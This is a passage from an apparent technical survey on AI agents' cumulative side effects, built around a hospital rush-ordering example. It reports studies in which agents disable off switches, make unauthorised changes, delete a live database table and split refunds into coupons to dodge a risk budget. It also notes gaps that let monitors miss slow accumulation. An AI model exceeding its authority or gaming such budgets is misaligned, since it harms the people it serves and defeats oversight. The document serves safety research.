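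Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, warn that real feedback can also be biased or late. They add that side effects are usually hard to identify at the design stage if they don't stop an agent from finishing its task. Lost goodwill, for example, doesn't interfere with the task until the gloves run out.

Safety engineers have more systematic ways to look for omitted variables. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed, a team applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to each part of a plant and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, the team asks whether harm could follow if a controller fails to take a control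 action, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. The team repeats this for each control action.

These questions don't require a list of variables, so they can bring up goodwill. If a team applies "more" to rush orders and asks what would happen if the hospital placed many more of them, an experienced buyer may well answer that the supplier would get annoyed. But the team may also take "more" to mean one very large order and talk about storage space. A team looking for slow accumulation could add its own guide word, such as "again", and ask what each action leaves behind after 200 repetitions and what removes it. For a spray can, this means asking what happens to the gas. A chemist in 1930 might not have known the answer, but the team would have recorded the question as unanswered.

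How much a team finds depends heavily on the method and the people. In *Assessing the Validity of Prospective Hazard Analysis Methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two structured workshops on the same clinic for patients taking blood-thinning drugs. One identified 61 risks and the other 72, and each missed more than half of what the other found. The workshops' findings also overlapped little with the risks the clinic already knew about from incident investigations and staff interviews.

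### Estimating what nobody has found

The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how many items both have missed. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it finds half of all hazards, its 15 are half of 30. In general the estimate is

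N = (first list × second list) / overlap = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different hazards, so about five remain unfound. With numbers this small, chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. A standard 95% interval for the total extends to about 36, which would leave 11 unfound.

For the clinic, each workshop found fewer than half of the risks the other found, so they had at most 30 in common. The formula then gives a total of at least 146 risks. The workshops found at least 103 between them, and at least 43 would remain unfound. The estimate of 43 could be too high, because the two methods directed attention to different parts of the clinic's work, which reduces the overlap even if few risks remain.

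The formula assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a hazard the first team found than one it missed. That is rarely true, because some hazards are obvious to everyone. Suppose there are 75 hazards, 9 obvious and 66 obscure. Both teams find all the obvious ones. The first team also finds 11 obscure ones, and the second finds 6, including one of those 11. The lists again contain 20 and 15 hazards with 10 in common, so the formula still estimates that five hazards remain unfound, when 50 do.

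Blind spots that both teams share have the same effect. If neither team thinks about slow accumulation, hazards of that kind appear on neither list and do not change the estimate, however many there are. A small estimate is therefore weak evidence that few stocks like goodwill were omitted, unless at least one team was looking for them.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) compared such estimates with the true number of faults, using data from real inspections of software documents. With too few inspectors, no version of the calculation was accurate enough, and some greatly underestimated the remaining faults. The paper recommends a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. This version needs more than two lists, and it still cannot count faults that no inspector would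 ever notice. At the hospital, a second team of buyers would probably repeat much of the first team's list. A team that included the supplier's dispatcher would be more likely to add goodwill to it.

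## Penalties on side effects and what they can protect

A hospital can search its records, run experiments and question its buyers, and still not think of goodwill. Another approach is to limit the agent's effect on everything, so that nobody has to list what must stay the same. But holding every unmentioned attribute fixed may leave the agent nothing useful to do, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content feed example. Researchers have therefore tried penalizing side effects instead of forbidding them.

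### A price on changing the world

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step. The agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state after the agent's action, and s′ is a baseline state to compare it with. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how much the deviation costs.

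Suppose a robot has to cross a room and a vase stands on the shortest path. Walking around the vase takes only a little longer, so a small penalty for breaking it is enough to protect it. If the robot has to make an omelette, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. A flat ban on irreversible actions would also protect the vase, but it would prevent the robot from making the omelette.

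### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the customer eats the sushi, the world no longer matches the starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the sushi off the belt first. They call this behavior interference.

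An inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. This baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. In the baseline the vase is broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

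*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The penalty for lifting the vase off the conveyor belt applies once, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, its fall has become part of the baseline. An inaction rollout deals with this by using a model to predict two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start.

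In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be switched off unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the penalty depends on how long it can stay on. If the agent does nothing in the first step, it can still disable the switch in the second, so comparing the two actions after one step shows little difference. With the discount factor from their experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 under this comparison and 250 under a comparison with actually being switched off.

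### Measuring the deviation

One measure is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In a world without chance, it equals γ^N if the best route takes N steps, where γ is 1 or slightly less. The unreachability of the baseline is

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

A single irreversible action raises the penalty to its maximum of 1, so a robot that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking 99 more.

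Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over every state x in the set of states S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

One penalty on side effects is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

Attainable utility replaces the states with a set G of goals, each with its own reward function. Let V_g(s) be the most reward the agent could collect from state s if g were its goal. The measure is

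d(s; s′) = (1/|G|) Σ |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|

Designers can choose the goals at random. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, partly because an agent that disables its off switch gains the ability to pursue almost any goal. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with the inaction baseline. Agents disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, but left it alone when the measures counted every change. However, penalizing gains also discourages useful improvements.

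### Results in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in small grid worlds, including the sushi belt and the vase belt. In another of these worlds, a box blocks the agent's way. Any push is irreversible in the strict sense, but pushing the box right leaves it movable, while pushing it down wedges it in a corner. An agent passes this test only if its penalty depends on how much damage it does.

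| Baseline and measure | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase off the belt | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, unreachability | yes | yes | no |
| Starting state, relative reachability or attainable utility | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction, unreachability | yes | only with γ = 1 | no |
| Inaction, relative reachability | yes | only with γ = 1 and counting only losses | yes |
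| Inaction, attainable utility | yes | sometimes, if counting only losses | yes |
| Stepwise, unreachability | yes | yes | no |
| Stepwise, relative reachability or attainable utility | yes | yes | yes |

The stepwise baseline did best, but the researchers used two things that a hospital would lack. They chose β for each world using a score that included the side effects, and they gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

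The later paper *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar measure from a simpler idea. Side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place, so the agent earns extra reward for remaining able to complete a randomly chosen future task. To prevent interference, the agent gets credit only to the extent that the task would also have been possible if it had followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing from the start. If the task takes n steps from the actual state and m from the baseline state, the credit in a deterministic environment is min(γ^n, γ^m), which creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

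They tested this on puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can reach them faster by wedging boxes against the walls. In a puzzle with two boxes, an agent rewarded for keeping the starting state reachable wedged both, because collecting a coin had already made that state unreachable. The future-task agent wedged neither. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent using a neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

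### A larger and less predictable world

SafeLife is a grid game with billions of possible states, in which patterns of cells live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, said that penalties on side effects needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made attainable utility work there with a single auxiliary goal. A neural network learned to compress the agent's view into one number, and the goal was to make that number high. They scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells, which its task reward ignored.

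| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

With a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects in two of the tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward. The weight of the attainable-utility penalty must be chosen carefully, because the agent stopped moving when the weight was high.

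### Three rush orders a day under a penalty

Suppose the hospital's model does include goodwill and the strict supplier's threshold of 60. Without a penalty, the agent would place three rush orders a day, and doing nothing means placing none.

| Day | Lost goodwill after the day's orders | If the agent had skipped only that day | If it had never placed a rush order | Extra days of slow delivery in the rollout |
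|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 41.6 | 40.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 79 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 60.1 | 58.6 | 0 | 1 |

With the stepwise baseline, the difference is 1.5 units every day, because each day's baseline already includes all earlier losses. If the penalty is proportional to this difference, it is the same for the 240th order as for the first. When all orders are equally valuable, the agent places all of them if each is worth more than the penalty and none if each is worth less. A limit on the running total could allow two orders a day, which are harmless, and prevent three, but a fixed penalty per order can't.

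With the inaction baseline, the penalty at least reflects the accumulated total, since the difference from the baseline grows to 59.8 by day 79. But a proportional penalty still adds up to the same amount for every order, whenever the agent places it. Each order adds half a unit that fades by 2% a day, which sums to 0.5/0.02 = 25 units of penalty over time.

A penalty based on slow deliveries works better because it jumps at the threshold. The rollout compares a future in which the agent orders today and then stops with one in which it stops immediately. For the first 79 days, the loss stays below 60 in both futures, so the penalty is zero. The agent will order again tomorrow, but the rollout leaves that order out. On day 80, the rollout first predicts a slow delivery. If β is large enough, the agent places two orders that day instead of three and keeps the loss just under 60 afterwards.

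Deliveries then stay punctual, but the hospital has no margin left, so one extra rush order from a nurse pushes the loss over the threshold. The length of the rollout also matters. Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked no further than the ninth step, and a supplier that reviews its customers once a quarter might react long after that.

Reachability is a poor measure for a stock that drains. Lost goodwill returns if the hospital waits, so with γ = 1 the agent gets no penalty for losing it. With γ = 0.99 the agent is penalized for the waiting time, but each added day adds less to the penalty as the wait grows. On day 1, three rush orders put the state in which the loss is below 1 unit 21 days away, which lowers that state's reachability from 1 to 0.81. On day 80, three rush orders put it 203 days away instead of 202, which lowers its reachability by about 0.001.

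The stepwise baseline also gives the agent no reason to repair damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens a door to go to a shop. Unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty. The hospital's agent would similarly gain nothing by winning back goodwill with, say, a steady standing order. If the penalty counted improvements as changes, the agent might even be penalized for doing so.

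They therefore recommend applying the baseline from the start. This can reintroduce offsetting, which they suggest preventing through the task reward. An agent that earns reward for as long as the vase is intact, instead of once for lifting it off the belt, has no reason to put it back on the belt.

Someone must still decide what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so a penalty with that baseline would not count coffee spilled in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, a hospital that ordered nothing might lose its supplier, so a penalty with that baseline would hardly count the damage from rush orders. Placing only standard orders is a more sensible baseline, but someone who understands the hospital has to choose it.

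### When the model omits goodwill

The hospital's real model represents two mornings that differ only in goodwill as the same state, so R and V have the same values on both. The agent's penalty therefore includes nothing for the lost goodwill itself, whatever the baseline, the measure or β. The farm scheduler's penalty likewise includes nothing for phosphorus in a lake that its model omits. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues classify relative reachability as a method for side effects the agent can observe.

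In the grid-world and SafeLife experiments, the agents could see the vases, boxes and green cells as part of the state. The designers had left these objects out of only the task reward, so the experiments did not test whether a side-effect penalty can protect variables missing from the state.

Turner and colleagues suggest a partial answer: a large effect tends to matter for many goals at once. Spilled paint in a factory, for example, interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few random goals should therefore tend to preserve its ability to pursue the goals people care about, even if nobody has written those down. Five random goals were enough in their small worlds, although they would have expected to need an enormous number if the values of different goals were unrelated. The SafeLife result with one goal also supports this idea.

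This argument works for the hospital after day 80. Slow deliveries make it harder to fill any shelf, so they affect almost any goal that involves supplies. An agent that learned its attainable values from experience could learn that heavy rush ordering lowers those values, even without a variable for goodwill.

Before day 80, the lost goodwill has not changed what the hospital can achieve in any variable it tracks, so the number of auxiliary goals makes no difference. Even if each lost unit of goodwill delayed deliveries by three minutes, one rush order would add only a minute and a half of delay, which ordinary variation would hide. Correlated goals protect well against sudden, large effects but do little against small additions to a stock.

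### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents rarely come with a list of states or a value function. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility by using scores from other models instead. Each scoring model i gives an action a score q_i(s, a), and the penalty is the total difference from the scores of a cautious default action a₀:

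Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

The agent chooses the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is its own score for the action. The weight λ rises after harmful actions and falls after harmless ones, which keeps the rate of harm near a chosen target. In a text adventure where people had labelled the unethical actions, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% without the penalty. It fell to 12.7% with a target of 15%, and the agent's reward did not fall. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but the average reward dropped from 54.0 to 39.5.

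Scoring models can contribute knowledge that nobody put into a world model. A model given the hospital's order history might well give the twentieth rush order a lower score because suppliers dislike such orders. But when harm accumulates slowly, the adjustment of λ would make the agent less cautious as the danger grew. With Overman and Bayati's settings for the 5% target, each harmless step lowers λ by 0.005. Over the 79 days before the supplier slows down, λ would fall by about 0.4, which is about half its average peak of 0.82 in the game.

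Developers can also train a model to consider what its tools do. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) labelled every tool in a simulated office by its effect, such as reading data, making a correctable change or doing something irreversible. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on correct examples that followed rules based on these labels. Its success on familiar kinds of task rose from 53% to 99%. Before training, it took 94 irreversible actions without the user's confirmation in 498 tasks, and afterwards it took none.

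The caution did not carry over well to unfamiliar tools. In an online shop the model had never seen, success rose from 74% to between 79% and 83%, depending on the training data. But unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds also rose, from 7 to between 24 and 37 in 547 tasks. The model had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools, rather than before irreversible actions in general. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names in training reduced the lower figure only from 24 to 19. Even perfect training of this kind would not protect the supplier's goodwill, because a manager who confirmed rush orders one at a time would probably approve all 240.

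Benchmarks now measure how often agents make changes nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on work with email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change with a list of what the user had authorised. Of 2,211 runs, 15.2% included an unauthorised change. Many of these came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. This comparison catches an agent that emails the wrong person, but it never counts an authorised action as a side effect, however much the action's effects add up.

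Whether a model will use resources to avoid a visible side effect depends heavily on its instructions. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models direct tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go round it, usually for two units of fuel. With a briefing that asked for moral conduct, the models drove over between 0.4% and 98.8% of the animals they met. When the briefing did not mention morality, all six reasoning models drove over more than 84%. Adding four lines about how the tractor works to the moral briefing raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 4% to 39%. These models could see the animal and how much fuel it would take to spare it when they chose, whereas the hospital's agent knows much less about its supplier.

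Other researchers try to make agents recognise irreversible actions or undo bad ones. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) reports that vision-language models, when asked, could barely recognise irreversible states in a robot's camera images. A simple classifier trained on such a model's internal features could recognise them, but detectors of this kind failed on structurally different tasks. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combined an estimate of reversibility with a way to roll back bad steps. This cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by over 99% in two simulated environments, with most of the benefit coming from the rollback.

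Rollback is harder outside a simulator. An agent can always delete text from its own context, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out, but it can only partly undo its changes to the outside world. If the hospital cancels a rush order, its spending and expected inventory return to their earlier values, but the dispatcher has already pulled a driver off another route.

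## Cumulative budgets and limits on exposure

A penalty in the agent's reward works only if it outweighs what the agent gains by acting. A program outside the agent can instead enforce a budget by adding up the effects of all the agent's actions and blocking any action that would take the total over a limit. A hospital that knew about goodwill could easily keep a budget for it. A budget can sometimes protect even things nobody has named, and mathematicians have proved this for personal data.

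### A budget for lost privacy

Suppose the hospital lets researchers ask statistical questions about its patients, such as how many have diabetes. It adds a little random noise to each answer and never releases individual records. Each answer still reveals slightly more about every patient, and someone who asks enough questions can average out the noise and infer one person's diagnosis.

Differential privacy measures this leak. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A method of answering, M, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring databases D₀ and D₁ and every set of answers S,

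P(M(D₀) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₁) ∈ S) + δ

Here δ is a small probability, unrelated to the daily addition in the stock equation. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one patient's record can make an answer at most about 10.5% more likely.

When the hospital answers k questions, these factors multiply, and (e^ε)^k = e^(kε). Under basic composition, k answers that are each (ε, δ)-private are therefore (kε, kδ)-private together. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) notes that for some methods of answering, the total reaches kε unless the hospital accepts a larger δ.

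Advanced composition accepts a slightly larger δ in return for a smaller ε. If δ′ is the extra allowance, roughly the chance that the bound fails, *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives the total as

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The first term grows only with the square root of k because the leaks partly cancel. One noisy answer makes a diagnosis look more likely, and the next may make it look less likely. The second term covers the leakage that does not cancel.

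For 100 questions at ε = 0.1, the basic bound is 10. With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the advanced bound is 4.80 + 1.05 = 5.85. Because ε is an exponent, a total of 10 allows the answers to shift the odds of a diagnosis 22,000-fold, while 5.85 allows a shift of about 350-fold. With the same ε and δ′, the basic bound is lower for 28 questions or fewer.

Neither figure would reassure a patient. A hospital that wants to keep the total at 1 has to stop after ten such answers or make each answer less precise. To answer 100 questions, it would have to lower ε for each answer to 0.01 under the basic bound or about 0.02 under the advanced one, which usually requires ten times or about five times as much noise. The hospital can't take back an answer, so the recovery rate is zero and waiting does not restore the budget.

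The bounds hold no matter how much the attacker already knows. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the formal test, in which the attacker chooses the two neighbouring databases and can base each question on the earlier answers.

The hospital doesn't need to list its patients' secrets, because the definition covers every pair of neighbouring databases and every possible answer. The same ε limits what anyone can learn from a patient's record about a diagnosis, a pregnancy or an address. But every release has to pass through one program that keeps the total, called a privacy accountant. If a clerk emails a spreadsheet to a friend, or another hospital answers questions about the same patients from a separate budget, the recorded total is too low.

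Rush orders are harder to budget for because the hospital doesn't know in advance how much goodwill an order will use up, whereas it chooses how much noise to add to an answer and so knows ε before releasing it. Goodwill, free memory and phosphorus in a lake also have no common unit.

### Daily limits on water pollution

The US Clean Water Act requires a pollution budget for polluted waters, such as the lake downstream of the farm. For each pollutant that keeps a lake or river from meeting water quality standards, the state must set a total maximum daily load (TMDL), the most the water can receive and still meet the standard. The state then divides the load among the sources. Factories and sewage works need permits consistent with the TMDL because they discharge through pipes. Runoff from fields and streets also gets a share, but federal law relies mainly on landowners to reduce it voluntarily.

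GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2013), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a body of water in California that could meet its nitrogen standard only if pipes discharged no more than 5.5 pounds a day and runoff carried no more than 8.5 pounds. The runoff actually carried about 84 pounds a day, so the water would have received about six times its total limit even if every pipe had been closed.

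GAO surveyed the officials responsible for a representative sample of 191 TMDLs, all more than five years old. Where officials knew the outcome, they reported that 83% of TMDLs had met their targets for pipes, which need permission to discharge, but only 20% had met their targets for runoff, which does not. They did not know the outcome for 36% of the pipe targets and 48% of the runoff targets.

Meeting a target also may not restore the water. Experts reviewed 25 of the TMDLs for GAO and found that 17 did not show that dealing with the named causes would be enough to do so. One TMDL, for a mining area in Maryland, had a realistic plan to make the water less acidic but did not address the physical damage that mining had probably done to the streams. The water could therefore meet its acidity target and still be unfit for its intended use.

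*Dirty Water* (Brett, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of waters with TMDLs have improved significantly. The analysis does not yet account for other changes in the environment, so it does not show what would have happened without TMDLs. The records are also poor. Some states take a water body off the list of impaired waters as soon as it has an approved TMDL, even if it is still polluted.

Brett names Chesapeake Bay as one of the successes. According to the Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals*, by 2025 the surrounding states and Washington, D.C., had achieved all of the planned reduction in sediment, 90% of the reduction in phosphorus and 57% of the reduction in nitrogen. These figures are model estimates. Upgrades to wastewater plants account for 64% of the nitrogen reductions since 2009. The original deadline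 was 2025, but the states will now work towards the same targets until 2030 and then revised ones until 2040.

The Bay's budget also depended on the Conowingo Reservoir, on the Susquehanna River, which trapped sediment and nutrients before they could reach the Bay but was filling up. Planners assumed in the 2010 TMDL that it would continue to trap them, but Linker, Batiuk and colleagues report that the reservoir is now nearly full after almost a century. More pollution therefore reaches the Bay even if no farm or factory upstream releases more. The planners knew the reservoirs would fill but misjudged how soon, expecting it to happen between 2025 and 2040. According to Currey (2016), states would have to offset the extra pollution under the TMDL if monitoring showed that the dam was trapping less.

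### A running record of an agent's actions

*SafetyDrift* describes a monitor that tracks the most sensitive data a language-model agent has seen so far, on a scale from none to credentials, and the most powerful tool it has used, from reading files to using the network. It also notes whether the latest action is reversible. Twelve rules turn these three values into a risk level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent that has seen sensitive data and used the network commits a violation if it takes an irreversible action.

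The researchers ran a Claude Sonnet agent 357 times on 40 simulated office and programming tasks. From 285 of these runs, they estimated the probability that an agent at each risk level would move to another level at the next step. The monitor uses these estimates to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps and intervenes if that chance is too high. On the other 72 runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and raised false alarms in 38.2%.

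This comparison favors the monitor because the rules that classify an agent's actions for it also produced most of the labels that defined a violation. The other judge had to match those rules without having seen them. The type of task also strongly predicted the result. All 100 runs on communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 on data handling, but only 6 of the 157 on system administration and debugging did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without observing the agent, would have caught 97% of the violations in the full set and raised false alarms in 12% of the safe runs.

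SafetyDrift's record also doesn't add up repeated actions, so an agent that has read one confidential file has the same record as one that has read a thousand. If the hospital's agent reads internal stock levels and sends a rush order over the network, its risk level would be "mild" after the first order and still "mild" after the 240th. The monitor is designed to detect dangerous combinations of actions and would not detect slow accumulation, even in the dimensions it tracks.

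### A charge for every action

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a scheme based on insurance that tracks an agent's cumulative risk against a fixed budget. Before each action with a side effect, a program compares the action's risk with that of a safe default, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The difference is the action's toll, which the program estimates on the high side. If the remaining budget covers the estimate, the program subtracts it and allows the action. Otherwise it blocks the action, takes the safe default or asks a human.

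The program keeps the total of its estimated tolls within the starting budget. If every estimate is at least as high as the true toll, the true tolls also add up to no more than that budget. So if there is a 95% chance that all the estimates are high enough, there is at least a 95% chance that the true total stays within the budget.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) also shows how to stop an agent from splitting up an action to avoid the toll. The toll has to depend on the running total, so that ten small payments incur the same total toll as one large payment of the same amount. Chen tested this with refunds. Under the first version of the rules, a $500 refund needed 675 units of budget, so a budget of 500 blocked it. Ten $50 coupons needed no budget, because each was below the limit for small payments, so the agent could still give away $500.

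The revised rule adds a penalty of 1.5 units for every dollar above a running total of $50, so the coupons' total penalty is also 675. If the program assessed the coupons one at a time, it would still allow seven, since the first has no penalty and the next six have a penalty of 75 each. The program calculates the penalty for the whole set before it allows the first coupon. This method works only for payments counted in the same running total, such as one customer's payments over a set period. An agent that can spread payments over several accounts or wait for a new period may still avoid the penalty.

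In a simulation of five customer-service cases, a larger budget let the agent do more but also increased the losses.

| Budget | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

Authority here is the weighted share of the agent's proposed actions that were permitted, so it doesn't measure tasks completed. At a budget of 400, the agent kept nearly two-thirds of its authority, and losses were 83% lower than with no limit. Chen invented the cases and the losses, so a real business could see a very different trade-off.

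A useful intermediate budget was harder to find for databases. In a live test, three models proposed changes to a real database. With a budget of 500, they did no damage in any of 30 runs, because the budget was too small to cover any damaging action. With a budget of 6,500, both GPT models deleted a table that was still in use, and did so in all five of their runs on that task.

The scheme applies a toll only to effects on external systems that the contract names, such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to other people. A rush order would count as an external commitment, but its toll would include lost goodwill only if the estimate of future losses did. Reading, adding new records and making small payments, three of the seven classes of action, carry no toll. The stored notes that made agents leak more in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiments would probably count as new records,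 so an agent could add them without limit.

### Caps on actions and pauses for recovery

A cap on the number of actions doesn't require anyone to name what the actions affect. Let a be the most that one action can add to some stock, and let z₀ be the starting level. Draining can only lower the stock, so after N actions it is at most

z₀ + Na

This holds at once for every stock to which each action adds a bounded amount, including stocks that nobody has thought of. But the bound may be far above the level at which harm begins. To keep a stock below its threshold Z, the cap must satisfy N < (Z − z₀)/a. The stock that can take the fewest actions sets the limit, as with the catch-all variable in a conservative world model. To tell whether a cap is safe, we need to know a, Z and the starting level z₀ for that stock, or at least a lower bound on how many actions it can take.

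With the strict supplier, each rush order adds half a unit of lost goodwill, and the threshold is 60 units. If none has been lost at the start, the hospital can safely place 119 orders, even if it places them all on one day and no goodwill ever returns. After that it can place no more. A cap on the agent's running time has the same effect if the number of orders it can place each day is limited. Either cap has to cover all the agent's runs together, because lost goodwill carries over from one run to the next.

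A cap on the rate of actions allows more work, but it limits the stock only if the stock drains. The table compares several limits for an agent that would otherwise place three rush orders a day.

| Limit on rush orders | Orders allowed in 360 days | Highest loss if 2% returns each day | If nothing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,080 | 75 | reaches 60 on day 40 |
| 119 in total | 119 | at most 59.5 | at most 59.5 |
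| Two a day | 720 | 50 | reaches 60 on day 60 |
| 60 in each 30-day period | 720 | 66 | can reach 60 on day 31 |
| Three a day for 30 days, then a 12-day pause | 792 | 59.6 | reaches 60 on day 52 |

A cap of two orders a day allows the same number of orders as a cap of 60 in each 30-day period, but only the daily cap keeps the loss below 60 when goodwill returns over time. Under the 30-day cap, the agent could place all 60 orders on the first day of each period. The loss would then pass 60 at the start of the fourth period because too little goodwill would have returned by then.

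A pause lets goodwill recover without anyone measuring it, but someone has to choose its length. Twelve days is just long enough if 2% of the lost goodwill returns each day. If only 1.5% returns, the loss reaches about 78 on the same schedule, and if none returns, the pause only delays the harm.

Experience can help the hospital choose a rate. If it has placed two rush orders a day for many years without trouble, any stock that drains within a few months has already come close to its highest level at that rate, so continuing at two a day is probably safe for that stock, even if nobody has identified it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a stock that never drains, and it doesn't justify a higher rate.

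SafetyDrift gives a rough idea of how much useful work a cap on steps would prevent. For all tasks combined, it estimates that an agent starting at the "safe" level has about a 5% chance of a violation within two steps, 27% within five and 53% within ten. The average run lasted 8.3 steps, so a cap low enough to make violations rare would leave many tasks unfinished. It would also cut short the debugging and system administration tasks, where the chance of a violation within five steps was below 5% at every risk level.

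The cap must also limit the size of each action, or the agent can place one enormous rush order instead of ten ordinary ones. It must cover everyone who draws on the same stock. If three hospitals share the strict supplier and each limits its agent to one rush order a day, the dispatcher still receives three a day, and deliveries slow on day 80.
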